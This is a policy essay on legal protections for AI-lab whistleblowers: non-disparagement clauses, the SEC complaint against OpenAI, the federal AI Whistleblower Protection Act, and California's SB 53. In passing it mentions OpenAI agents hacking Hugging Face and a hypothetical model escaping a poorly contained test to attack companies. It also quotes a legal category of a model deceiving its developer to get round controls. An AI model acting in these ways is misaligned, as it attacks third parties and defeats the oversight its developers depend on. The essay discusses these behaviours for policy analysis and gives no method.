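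Suppose nobody replies and the lab releases the model. She may think three days of silence mean the process has failed, while the directors may think they were entitled to wait for next week's meeting. If she then writes that the lab released the model without the biological test its policy requires, she reveals a confidential fact but nothing that would help anyone make a weapon. If she attaches the test questions and the model's answers to prove her point, she might reveal a great deal that would help someone make one. A better rule would protect the first disclosure but not the second, and would set a deadline for a reply.

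She might also be wrong, because she could not open the folder containing the result. The lab could then rebut her accusation only by publishing its own records. As a condition of protecting her, it could fairly require her to meet the reasonable-belief standard from whistleblower law.

A product manager who plans to skip a test before a launch has good reason to exclude an employee who might speak publicly about it, while one who has run every test loses little by inviting her. So some of the exclusion that Achiam predicted would come from the people she ought to be watching. But honest managers might also hesitate to invite her, because an engineer who distrusts a test that everyone else thinks the model has passed is less likely to say so if the remark could end up in a newspaper. Her colleagues would then miss a warning they needed.

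How much harm this would do depends partly on whether safety staff attend launch meetings only by invitation. If the lab's rules require one of them to approve each release, a product manager can't exclude that person, though he can still settle matters informally beforehand. The evidence for either side is thin, as Achiam was making a prediction and Askell was describing her own career. In this example, at least, Achiam seems right about the letter's loose wording and mostly wrong about the idea behind it. Honest colleagues would have little to fear from a narrow right to reveal, after a fixed wait, that a required test did not take place.

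### What the labs had adopted by late 2026

The labs have moved furthest on non-disparagement clauses. OpenAI dropped them from its standard exit papers and Anthropic from its severance agreements, while Google stopped short of deleting the clause from existing contracts. OpenAI told Android Authority that it had released all former employees, but the releases were not uniform. Its email to Saunders said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, got an actual release but had to ask permission to mention it because he was still bound to keep the agreement's existence secret. Barnes noticed that her agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, which left the legal status of an email unclear. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who had broken the story, said that everyone she knew of who had signed after 2019 had received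 an email, except people with mutual agreements, and that those who had signed earlier could reliably get a release by asking.

Progress on anonymous reporting is partial. According to OpenAI's published policy, its anonymous Integrity Line dates to April 2024, before the letter. OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations and may share some with the board's audit committee. The line doesn't send reports to a regulator or an independent organisation. Askell said Anthropic also had an anonymous hotline in 2024, for breaches of its own safety policy.

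Open criticism has become much more common. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), relaying an Axios report, describes researchers who publicly criticise their employers' decisions and have considerable freedom to discuss their work. But it attributes their influence to intense competition for talent, in which some pay packages reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies tolerate a lot from people they badly need to keep, but a junior tester has no such protection unless the company has made a promise that also covers her.

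No leading lab appears to have accepted the right to publish as a last resort. OpenAI still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures, and cites national security as a reason. This ban is compatible with the letter's principle on open criticism, which makes an exception for trade secrets. However, OpenAI's confidentiality terms have covered far more than them.

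### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face. A week later, lab employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan reported that senior executives were among those who signed (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

The signatories warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's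 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Sam Altman had also at least partly come round to the idea. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him telling a podcast after the Hugging Face attack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

Far more people signed this statement than the 2024 letter, and a larger share signed by name. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the public list on the first day, when 267 of its 1,134 entries were anonymous. That is just under a quarter, compared with nearly half in 2024. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed by name, while none had in 2024.

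But the signatories asked for very different things. In 2024 they wanted their employers to give up legal rights, and in 2026 they wanted the government to prepare for something that two of the largest employers also said they wanted. Achiam, Nanda, Saunders and Ziegler all signed the 2026 statement, by which time Saunders and Ziegler worked at Anthropic. Achiam had not changed his position, because the statement discusses risk without disclosing anything confidential, as he had recommended in 2024.

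The statement is poor evidence that staff are free to reveal unwelcome facts, because it contains no information about what any lab has done, and OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly punish people for a view the companies themselves had endorsed. Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch also signed it while they were still at Google and, by their own later accounts, bound by a lifetime ban on criticising the company. The ban would not have stopped them signing, since the statement doesn't criticise Google. The anonymous signatures suggest that some people still felt exposed, although many anonymous signatories worked for companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI, and others may just have wanted to avoid online abuse.

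Staff have also spoken against their employers' interests, which is a better test of candour. Early in 2026 nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged both companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of their models. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* adds that the two companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time. While still at OpenAI, the safety researcher Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy to be allowed to say so. Another signatory, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in September. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports his concern that the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly.

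These people had real freedom to disagree, and OpenAI deserves some credit for Korbak's remark. But they were all giving opinions or objecting to policies that outsiders already knew about. Unwelcome research findings are closer to the case of the skipped test, and accounts of how OpenAI has handled them conflict. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* includes OpenAI's denial that it suppressed anything and its claim that it had expanded its economic research. It also notes that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, hinted at restrictions on research when he left in 2024.

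In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. All three had signed "Pacing the Frontier". On 8 October they published a letter, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, in which they worried that OpenAI's handling of the matter had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". The next day the company denied punishing them for speaking out. Its research leaders wrote that they could not do their work without "a high degree of trust", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Achiam, speaking for himself, had made much the same argument in 2024, and the company was now using it to defend the dismissals. An OpenAI employee who read both statements could reasonably conclude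 that it was still safe to call for slower AI development, but much less safe to tell an outsider about a skipped test.

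## The 2024 complaint to the SEC and the federal whistleblower bill

Lab employees are better protected when they report to the SEC, the US financial regulator, than when they talk to a newspaper, because a federal rule forbids companies to discourage reports to the SEC. In June 2024, the month of the Right to Warn letter, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the agency that the company's contracts broke that rule. Their lawyers wrote to the SEC's chairman on 1 July. That letter became public on 13 July, after the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, gave a copy to The Washington Post, which reported on it in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*.

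### Rule 21F-17 and OpenAI's contracts

Since 2011, SEC Rule 21F-17 has prohibited any action to impede someone from contacting SEC staff directly about a possible breach of securities law, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement for that purpose.

The SEC can fine a company for discouraging people from reporting to it without showing that anyone stayed silent. In its first such case, in 2015, it fined the engineering contractor KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could face discipline if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of nobody who had kept quiet as a result. Later penalties were much larger. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million over settlements that let clients answer the SEC's questions but not approach the agency themselves.

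The whistleblowers' lawyers complained of four terms in OpenAI's agreements:

- Criticism. The non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC. Anyone who tells the SEC that a company misled its investors is disparaging that company, so such a clause forbids the report.
- Permission. Staff needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The company could refuse, and even if it agreed, it would know who was reporting it. This is close to what KBR had done.
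- Secrecy about the agreements. Staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, so they could not show an illegal one to the agency able to punish the company for it.
- Awards. Staff gave up any payment they might receive for a report. The SEC pays for some tips, and since 2016 it has penalised companies that make departing staff waive the money, because people with nothing to gain are less likely to come forward.

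The exit agreement that Vox published in May 2024 supports the fourth complaint better than the first two, because departing employees who signed it waived awards but could still give information to government agencies. The lawyers may have been referring to other documents, since OpenAI also used separate employment and confidentiality agreements.

Being privately held would not have exempted OpenAI from the rule. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, $225,000 over separation agreements much like OpenAI's published terms. Monolith's agreements let departing staff report to the agency but made them give up any whistleblower award.

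### The company's reply and the SEC's silence

OpenAI answered that it had already made "important changes" to its departure papers to remove non-disparagement terms, according to Gadget Blog's *OpenAI whistleblowers call for SEC probe into NDAs*. The changes address the first complaint for people who left later, but not the waiver of awards or agreements already signed. The whistleblowers' lawyers had anticipated this kind of answer, pointing out that the SEC had sanctioned KBR even though the company corrected its wording and agreed to contact staff who had signed the old version. They wanted a penalty as a warning to other AI companies.

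The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. There is still no publicly known outcome. The SEC seldom announces that it is investigating a company and need not announce that it has stopped, so its silence does not mean it has cleared OpenAI. The agency generally has five years to seek a penalty, so for contracts signed in spring 2024 it would have until spring 2029.

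A penalty would have had limited value to most safety staff anyway. The rule protects reports about possible violations of securities law, which AI safety concerns only sometimes involve. If a lab falsely told investors during a funding round that it had tested every model for help with biological weapons, a researcher could report possible fraud. If the lab had made no such claim, she could report only the danger itself, which the SEC does not regulate. Employees also cannot enforce the rule themselves.

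In August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI's agreements might be "stifling your employees from making protected disclosures to government regulators." In May 2025 he introduced a bill that would protect employees who report dangers as well as crimes.

### What the Senate bill covers

Three Republican and three Democratic senators sponsored the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, 2025), and members of the House introduced a companion bill. The Senate bill is short, and much of its effect depends on how it defines its terms.

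The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* forbids employers to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise discriminate against current and former employees and independent contractors for making a protected report. The ban also covers the terms of "post-employment", which is important for former lab staff who still hold equity. The bill defines an employer as anyone in business who pays the person for work, so it applies to many businesses besides the labs.

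The report must concern one of two things. The first is an "AI security vulnerability", meaning any failure or lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or otherwise. The lapse doesn't have to be illegal or to have led to a theft. The weak defences against foreign spies that Leopold Aschenbrenner described in his memo about OpenAI would fit this definition.

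The other category, an "AI violation", is either a breach of any federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The reasonable-belief standard applies to both categories.

The bill protects disclosures to the Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement agencies, and any member or committee of Congress. It also protects disclosures within the company to a supervisor or to someone else "working for the employer" who the employee reasonably believes can investigate or act. Aschenbrenner sent his memo to leaders of the company, who would qualify, and to a couple of board members, who might not if they were outside directors. The bill does not protect disclosures to journalists, the public or outside evaluators.

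An employee who suffers retaliation complains first to the Secretary of Labor. If there is no final decision within 180 days, she can take the case to federal court and have a jury trial. As under California law, she only has to show that her report contributed to the employer's action against her, and the employer must then prove that it would have done the same anyway. If she wins, she gets her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs.

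An employee may have less time to complain than summaries of the bill suggest. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives the time limit as six years, but the bill applies that limit to lawsuits, which she can file only after complaining to the Secretary of Labor. The bill borrows its procedure for those complaints from an aviation whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days. The Department of Labor applies a 90-day limit under the anti-money-laundering whistleblower law, which has the same structure. Unless Congress adds a longer deadline, an employee who waits four months to see a lawyer could lose her claim.

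Under the bill, no contract could waive these rights. An employer could not use an arbitration clause signed on joining to keep a whistleblower out of court, or a confidentiality agreement to take away protection for a report the bill covers.

### An example: the badly contained test

Suppose a lab plans to test on Friday how well an unreleased model can break into computer systems. The test environment is supposed to have no internet connection, but on Monday an engineer finds that it can still reach the internet through a server used for downloading software. She thinks the model is good enough to get out and attack real companies. Her manager says the team will close the gap after the test. On Wednesday she warns a senator's office, and three weeks later the lab dismisses her.

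No federal law sets standards for containing such a test, so she can't rely on the first branch of "AI violation". The hole isn't clearly a security vulnerability either. Somebody might acquire the model if it could send a copy of itself to an outside server, but not if it could only attack other companies.

She has a better case under the second branch. The danger is specific because she can name the flaw, the date and the likely victims. Disabling a hospital's computers would also be substantial harm, and she has watched her manager put off the repair. The lab could argue that it responded appropriately, perhaps because another engineer blocked the connection on Thursday. That should not defeat her claim if she reasonably believed on Wednesday that nobody would fix the flaw in time.

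Her choice of a senator also helps her. The federal office with the most experience of testing AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of a standards institute that calls itself non-regulatory. The center may therefore not count as "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", and a warning sent only to its officials might not qualify, even though they are the ones best able to understand it.

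Disclosing details of the test could cause her another problem, because the bill covers only a "lawful act" of providing information. If she revealed a trade secret, such as the design of the lab's test software, she would want to rely on the federal immunity for trade secrets disclosed to officials. That immunity applies only to reports of a suspected violation of law, and although the bill would define the lab's inaction as an "AI violation", it would not make it illegal. The lab's lawyers could therefore argue that her disclosure was unlawful and so unprotected. A judge might well reject an argument that would defeat so much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could rule it out by adding a sentence to the bill. For now, she would be wise to describe the flaw without giving details of the software.

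She would be in a weaker position if she had gone to the senator without first telling her manager. The lab could then say that it had not failed to respond, because nobody had told it about her concern.

This is one reason why Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response. They wrote their critique, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, for two non-profit groups that support the bill. The Whistleblower Protection Act for federal employees protects reports of a substantial and specific danger regardless of what the employer did about it. Gitau and colleagues warn that a company could point to any response, however cosmetic, and that courts would need years to decide what counts as appropriate. They somewhat overstate the burden when they write that the whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response,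 since a reasonable belief in both would be enough. But she would still have to persuade a jury that her belief about the response was reasonable, often without knowing what managers had done about the danger.

### Eighteen months in Congress

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two groups, including whistleblower organisations, consumer groups and AI safety campaigners, wrote to the committee's chairman in June 2025 to support it. The committee has not sent the bill to the full Senate.

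In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons therefore proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also praised the amendment for adding contractors, although they had noted a month earlier that S. 1792 already covers independent contractors. Unless the amendment covers a wider group, such as the employees of contracting firms, this improvement is smaller than their praise suggests.

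In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass the Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block by objecting. The attempt failed. The Legal 500 reported this without naming an objector, and on 5 November it described the Act as still pending.

At the start of December, Congress was still negotiating the defence bill, and lawmakers were pressing to add restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It was not yet clear whether the final text would include the whistleblower amendment. If Congress passes neither the amendment nor the Act by 3 January 2027, both will lapse and their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will control both chambers from that date. This will not necessarily hurt the Act's chances, since half its original sponsors were Democrats, but Grassley will no longer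 chair the Judiciary Committee.

### The Great American AI Act

A much larger proposal also contains whistleblower protections. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The act would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models.

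Sayidali and colleagues compared the House draft's whistleblower terms with those in Grassley's bill. They found that both proposals use the reasonable-belief standard, protect reports inside and outside the company, and bar arbitration clauses that employees sign before any dispute. But they ranked Grassley's bill the strongest and credited the House draft only "to an extent". They also thought the proposals shared their main weaknesses.

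The House draft could still make Grassley's bill more useful. If federal law required labs to report serious incidents, an employee who knew that her lab had concealed one could report a breach of law under the first branch of "AI violation", without having to argue about whether the danger was specific or the lab's response appropriate. But if the House draft overrode a state's AI safety law without clearly preserving its whistleblower protections, employees in that state could lose some of their existing protections.

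The draft's authors have since split it. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the original would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees. The draft's safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. By late November, Trahan was reworking that bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still discussing the whistleblower terms as part of a single draft, so the future of those terms is uncertain.

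### Three gaps

The first gap Sayidali and colleagues identify is that the bills help only people who have already spoken up. An employee who makes a protected report can resist a lawsuit over her confidentiality agreement. But the company can still ask every recruit to sign an agreement that appears to forbid such reports, which tends to deter people from making them. They want a ban, modelled on Rule 21F-17, that would make it an offence to impose such an agreement at all.

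Sayidali and colleagues open their article with Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, but S. 1792 would probably not have protected him. The bill forbids retaliation "because of" a report to the government or the employer, and OpenAI threatened the equity of everyone who would not sign, whether or not they had reported anything. A ban on impeding reports would have been more relevant to his case. Even then, OpenAI could have exempted reports to the government and still forbidden public criticism, and heSgave up his equity so that he could criticise the company publicly.

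The second gap is that the bill does not protect outsiders whom the lab does not pay. A lab may invite specialists to attack its model to find weaknesses, or give an academic special access without a fee. If the lab ends that access after an awkward finding, the bill gives them no claim because the lab never employed them. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

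That would be a sensible extension, but the bill's remedies were designed for employees. Double back pay would give nothing to a tester who was unpaid, and a court would have to decide whether it could order a lab to readmit a tester the lab no longer trusts. The lab might also have a fair reason to end access, for example if a tester copied data she had agreed to leave alone.

Equity is the third gap. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If an engineer with that pay, half of it in equity, were out of work for a year, double back pay would be about $557,000 counting only cash and about $1.1 million counting equity too. Courts disagree about how to treat unvested shares, and in one recent California case a court held that stock options were not wages. Vested equity is easier,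 because a court could treat its cancellation as a loss that the employer must compensate.

Sayidali and colleagues propose adding a sentence to the bill that would expressly make it unlawful to take back equity in retaliation. The bill's ban on discrimination after employment may already cover this, and might also cover shutting a former employee out of a tender offer. But without an explicit sentence in the statute, she might have to spend years in court to find out.

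Gitau and colleagues want to go further. They would presume that a dismissal within 90 days after a report was retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise. They would protect foreign employees who need the company's sponsorship to stay in the country, and would let the Secretary of Labor fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They would also protect employees who go public if other channels have failed or are plainly futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. Employees could skip the official channels altogether in cases of futility or serious and imminent danger, so this exception is wider than the last resort in the Right to Warn letter.

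### Reasons to narrow the bill

Few opponents have argued against the bill in public. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said on Lawfare's podcast *A Right to Warn* that, if anything, it "doesn't go far enough". OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* defends the bill as better than California's law, partly because the bill also protects employers' legitimate interests. But a company's lawyer could make at least three reasonable objections to the text.

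One objection to the bill is that it covers too much. The first part of its definition of "AI violation" includes any breach of federal law "committed during" the development of AI. A data labeller who reported unpaid overtime could qualify as an AI whistleblower and claim double back pay, although wage law already protects her. The bill also defines AI broadly enough to cover ordinary companies that use machine learning. Congress could limit the first part of the definition to laws about safety, security and fraud, or apply the Act only to companies that train the most advanced models. The second limit would exclude a hospital employee who discovers that a diagnostic system is missing cancers, so the first seems better.

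The second objection is that the phrase about an appropriate response serves a purpose. Labs test models for dangerous abilities because they expect to find some. If a lab discovers that a model can help design a pathogen and stops the release the next day, it has responded appropriately. Without the phrase, an employee could send details of the finding to any member of Congress and remain protected, even though she had no complaint about how the lab behaved. Gitau and colleagues see no clear benefit in the phrase, but withholding protection in such cases is one. A better draft might protect the report of any substantial and specific danger unless the employee knew that the company had already dealt with it. The employer would then have to prove what she knew, rather than argue that its response was appropriate.

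The third concern is secrecy. The bill does not require employees to use a secure channel or to leave out details that would help a thief. Not all members of Congress have staff who can handle such material, and the Constitution protects members from being sued for what they say in debate. Senator Grassley's office quotes him as saying that the legislation is not about "ending companies' rights to confidentiality", and the bill does leave confidentiality agreements in force for everything except protected reports. Similar rules have also long applied in other industries. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has allowed employees of public companies to report suspected fraud to any member of Congress. Instructions for making a weapon are more dangerous than financial records, though, and Congress could reasonably ask employees to send such instructions through a secure channel, provided it first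 sets one up.

### Would financial awards suit AI?

S. 1792 would compensate whistleblowers who suffer retaliation, but would not pay anyone for a tip. The SEC can pay people who voluntarily give it original information between 10% and 30% of the money it collects, if the information leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

If a researcher reports the lab that falsely told investors it tested every model for biological risks, and the SEC collects $40 million, her award would be between $4 million and $12 million. The SEC sets the percentage partly by how useful her information was and whether she delayed unreasonably in reporting it. The money comes from a fund financed by penalties, so defrauded investors do not pay for it. She can report anonymously through a lawyer, and the agency will normally keep her name from the public when it pays her. An award of that size could make up for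 lost equity and a career that may be over.

The False Claims Act, by contrast, lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. That person normally receives 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* credits whistleblowers with nearly $53 billion, or about 70%, of federal civil fraud recoveries from 1987 to 2023. The firm has an interest in financial awards for whistleblowers because it represents them, including those who complained about OpenAI, but the total suggests that awards bring in a lot of useful information.

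Both schemes depend on someone having to pay the government. In the example of the badly contained test, the lab has broken no law, so there is no penalty for the engineer to share. Adding an SEC-style award to S. 1792 alone would therefore not reward the warnings that make the bill unusual, those about dangers that break no law. An award could work alongside something like the House draft. If a lab delayed a required audit by 30 days and the government collected $1 million for each day, a 10% to 30% share would be worth $3 million to $9 million.

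Awards might also make colleagues warier of each other. Joshua Achiam feared that product teams would exclude safety staff who reserved the right to publish, and the teams would have more reason to do so if those staff could also become rich by reporting. The SEC has faced a similar problem with compliance officers and internal auditors, whose job is to look for wrongdoing. They generally cannot claim an award unless they first report inside the company and wait 120 days, with exceptions for urgent cases. An AI scheme would need a similar rule for safety testers, but 120 days would be far too long when a release is a week away.

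The government could instead pay a fixed sum for a warning that proves accurate and important, whether or not anyone had broken the law. Officials would then have to decide what a prevented disaster was worth without a penalty on which to base the amount. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting whistleblowers who win a retaliation case receive equity before it would normally vest, and compare the incentive to an SEC award. This wouldn't depend on a government fine, but it would reward only employees whose company punished them and who then won their case.

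## Whistleblower rules for AI in California, New York, Illinois and the EU

While S. 1792 is pending in Congress, insiders have to rely on state law or, in Europe, EU law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. In *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers*, Booth (2025) presents the bill's employee provisions as a response to concerns that staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had raised.

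### When a lab breaks its own policy

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. California's Attorney General can sue them for up to $1 million per violation if they fail to do so, make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or fail to report a serious incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

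For many insiders, the duties SB 53 places on labs matter more than its chapter on whistleblowers. Until 2026, a lab that skipped a step in its own safety policy might have broken no law, so California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, did not protect an employee who reported it. Skipping that step can now violate state law, and SB 53 expressly preserves the right of employees outside its whistleblower chapter to report such violations under section 1102.5. If a large lab's framework requires a biological test before every release and the lab skips one, any employee can report that to a manager or a government agency, and has a claim if the lab fires her for it.

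This protection depends on how the lab words its framework. An employee has something definite to report if the lab breaks a promise to "test every model for help with biological weapons before release", but very little if it promised only to "test models where appropriate". The lab's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague promises. A lab may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so an employee should check which version was in force before reporting a breach.

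### Dangers that break no law

SB 53 also protects warnings about lawful dangers, but only if they come from a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The whistleblower chapter defines four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death, injury or property damage;
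- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt;
- a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. Federal whistleblower law similarly refers to a "substantial and specific danger", but California also requires the danger to result from a catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological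 or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

This excludes many dangers. Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap in ordinary whistleblower law with a model that users could get to attack critical infrastructure, causing tens of millions of dollars of damage. That is far less than $1 billion, and the lab could also argue that the users directing the attack provided human oversight. Unless more than 50 people were likely to be badly hurt, this part of SB 53 would not protect an employee who reported the danger. She would be better protected if she reported that the lab had publicly misdescribed its test results, provided the false statement concerned catastrophic risk or the lab's compliance with its framework.

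SB 53 also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a lab's contract with a federal agency. It would give almost no protection to an employee in California who objected to military use of her lab's models, as Sofia Liguori did in London.

A covered employee may take her concern to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits journalists, outside evaluators and the Office of Emergency Services, even though that state office collects reports of AI incidents. Section 1102.5 would protect her if she told the office about a breach of law, but not if she reported only a danger. It is also unclear whether one senator counts as "a federal authority"; S. 1792 avoids this doubt by naming members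 of Congress.

### Three people with the same warning

Suppose three people in San Francisco know that a large lab's unreleased model, working on its own, can break into the systems that control a regional power grid. In tests, the safeguards stop it only four times in five, and the lab plans to release the model on Friday. The lab has run every test in its framework and has not lied, so none of the three can name a law it has broken.

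The first is a safety researcher who assesses the model's hacking skills, so she is a covered employee. She can identify the weakness and the date, and a long blackout could plausibly injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. She can warn the Attorney General, and the lab may not dismiss her for doing so or enforce a confidentiality agreement that forbids it.

The second is a product engineer who builds the customer interface and received the test results because someone copied him into an email. Assessing or managing this risk is not his job. He could argue that he was "addressing" it if he worked on the safeguards, but he does not, so SB 53 would not protect his warning. If the lab dismissed him for it, he would have to hope that a court found the dismissal contrary to public policy. He could pass the results to the safety researcher for her to report, though she might already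 have decided not to. He would be much better protected if the lab had skipped a test that its framework prescribed, because section 1102.5 would then apply.

The third helped to run the tests as a contractor until last month. SB 53 refers to an "employee" and doesn't mention contractors. She might still qualify, because California's Labor Code generally treats people who work for pay as employees unless the company proves they are independent. That is hard to prove of someone who did the lab's everyday work on its premises. But she has also left, and SB 53 doesn't mention former employees either. If she had warned a manager while she worked there and the lab punished her for it now, she would have a fair argument that she was protected, but her protection is doubtful if she speaks for the first time after leaving.

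She can no longer lose her job, but the lab could sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. SB 53 forbids labs from making contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report, so she could argue that the agreement was unlawful when she signed it. She would first have to show that she was an employee and that testing models made her a covered one. She could instead use the Office of Emergency Services' public form for reporting critical safety incidents, but the office doesn't have to review reports from the public, and the blackout she fears has not happened.

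SB 53's omission of former staff is serious. Leike, Saunders and Kokotajlo all made their best-known criticisms of OpenAI after resigning. But they made them in public, so the law would not have protected those statements even if it had covered former employees.

### Anonymous reports inside the lab

A large developer must give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously within the company. A good-faith belief in the danger or violation is enough to use this channel. The company must update the reporter every month on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken. To update an anonymous reporter, it needs something like a mailbox that the reporter can open with a code. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter has accused.

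The Californian channel meets part of the Right to Warn signatories' 2024 demand for an anonymous route to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation. It reaches the board, though a report may take three months to get there. A monthly update is also of little use to someone worried about a release that is days away, and the company has no duty to delay a release while it investigates.

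Under SB 53, an employee can use the anonymous channel if she acts in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. A sincere but careless employee could therefore use the channel as the law intends and have no claim under SB 53 if the lab identified and dismissed her.

The lab must tell covered employees about their rights. It can either display a notice at every workplace and send an equivalent to new and remote staff, or write to each covered employee once a year and get an acknowledgement. The yearly letter is probably better, because a notice on a wall is easy to ignore.

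SB 53 also bars labs from "making, adopting, enforcing, or entering into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Such a contract breaks the rule even if no one has tried to make a report. The contract may still forbid the employee to talk to the press. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to adopt the same rule for everyone.

### Remedies and the public count

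If a lab retaliates, the covered employee can sue. The burden of proof is the same as under section 1102.5, and the court can make the lab pay her legal fees.

A whistleblower's most useful remedy may be a temporary order, because a trial can take years. She can ask for one by showing reasonable cause to believe that the lab broke the law, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues as well as the harm to her. The order remains in force if the lab appeals. A dismissed researcher could be back at work, or at least on the payroll, while the dispute continues. The lab may still discipline her for unrelated conduct, so the case will often depend on whether the conduct was unrelated.

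In other respects SB 53 gives whistleblowers less than S. 1792 would. It doesn't provide double back pay, and its only mention of equity is a provision that a fall in its value doesn't count as property damage. The $1 million penalties are for breaches of the safety and reporting duties, and SB 53 sets no fine for retaliation. It also doesn't bar arbitration clauses, though California probably couldn't have done much about those, since federal law generally overrides state restrictions on them.

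From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the warnings from covered employees his office has reviewed. The employees' warnings are exempt from the state's public records law. This helps whistleblowers, since a rival or a journalist cannot request the file, but outsiders will learn only totals and whatever general description is safe to give. Because there are so few labs, even a description like "one report about weight security at a company in San Francisco" might identify somebody.

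The total will also be hard to interpret. It will leave out warnings made to managers, to federal agencies or through the anonymous channel, and anything product engineers report under section 1102.5. A low total could mean that the labs are careful, that they handle complaints well internally, or that covered employees are afraid to report to the state.

### Did California narrow the law too much?

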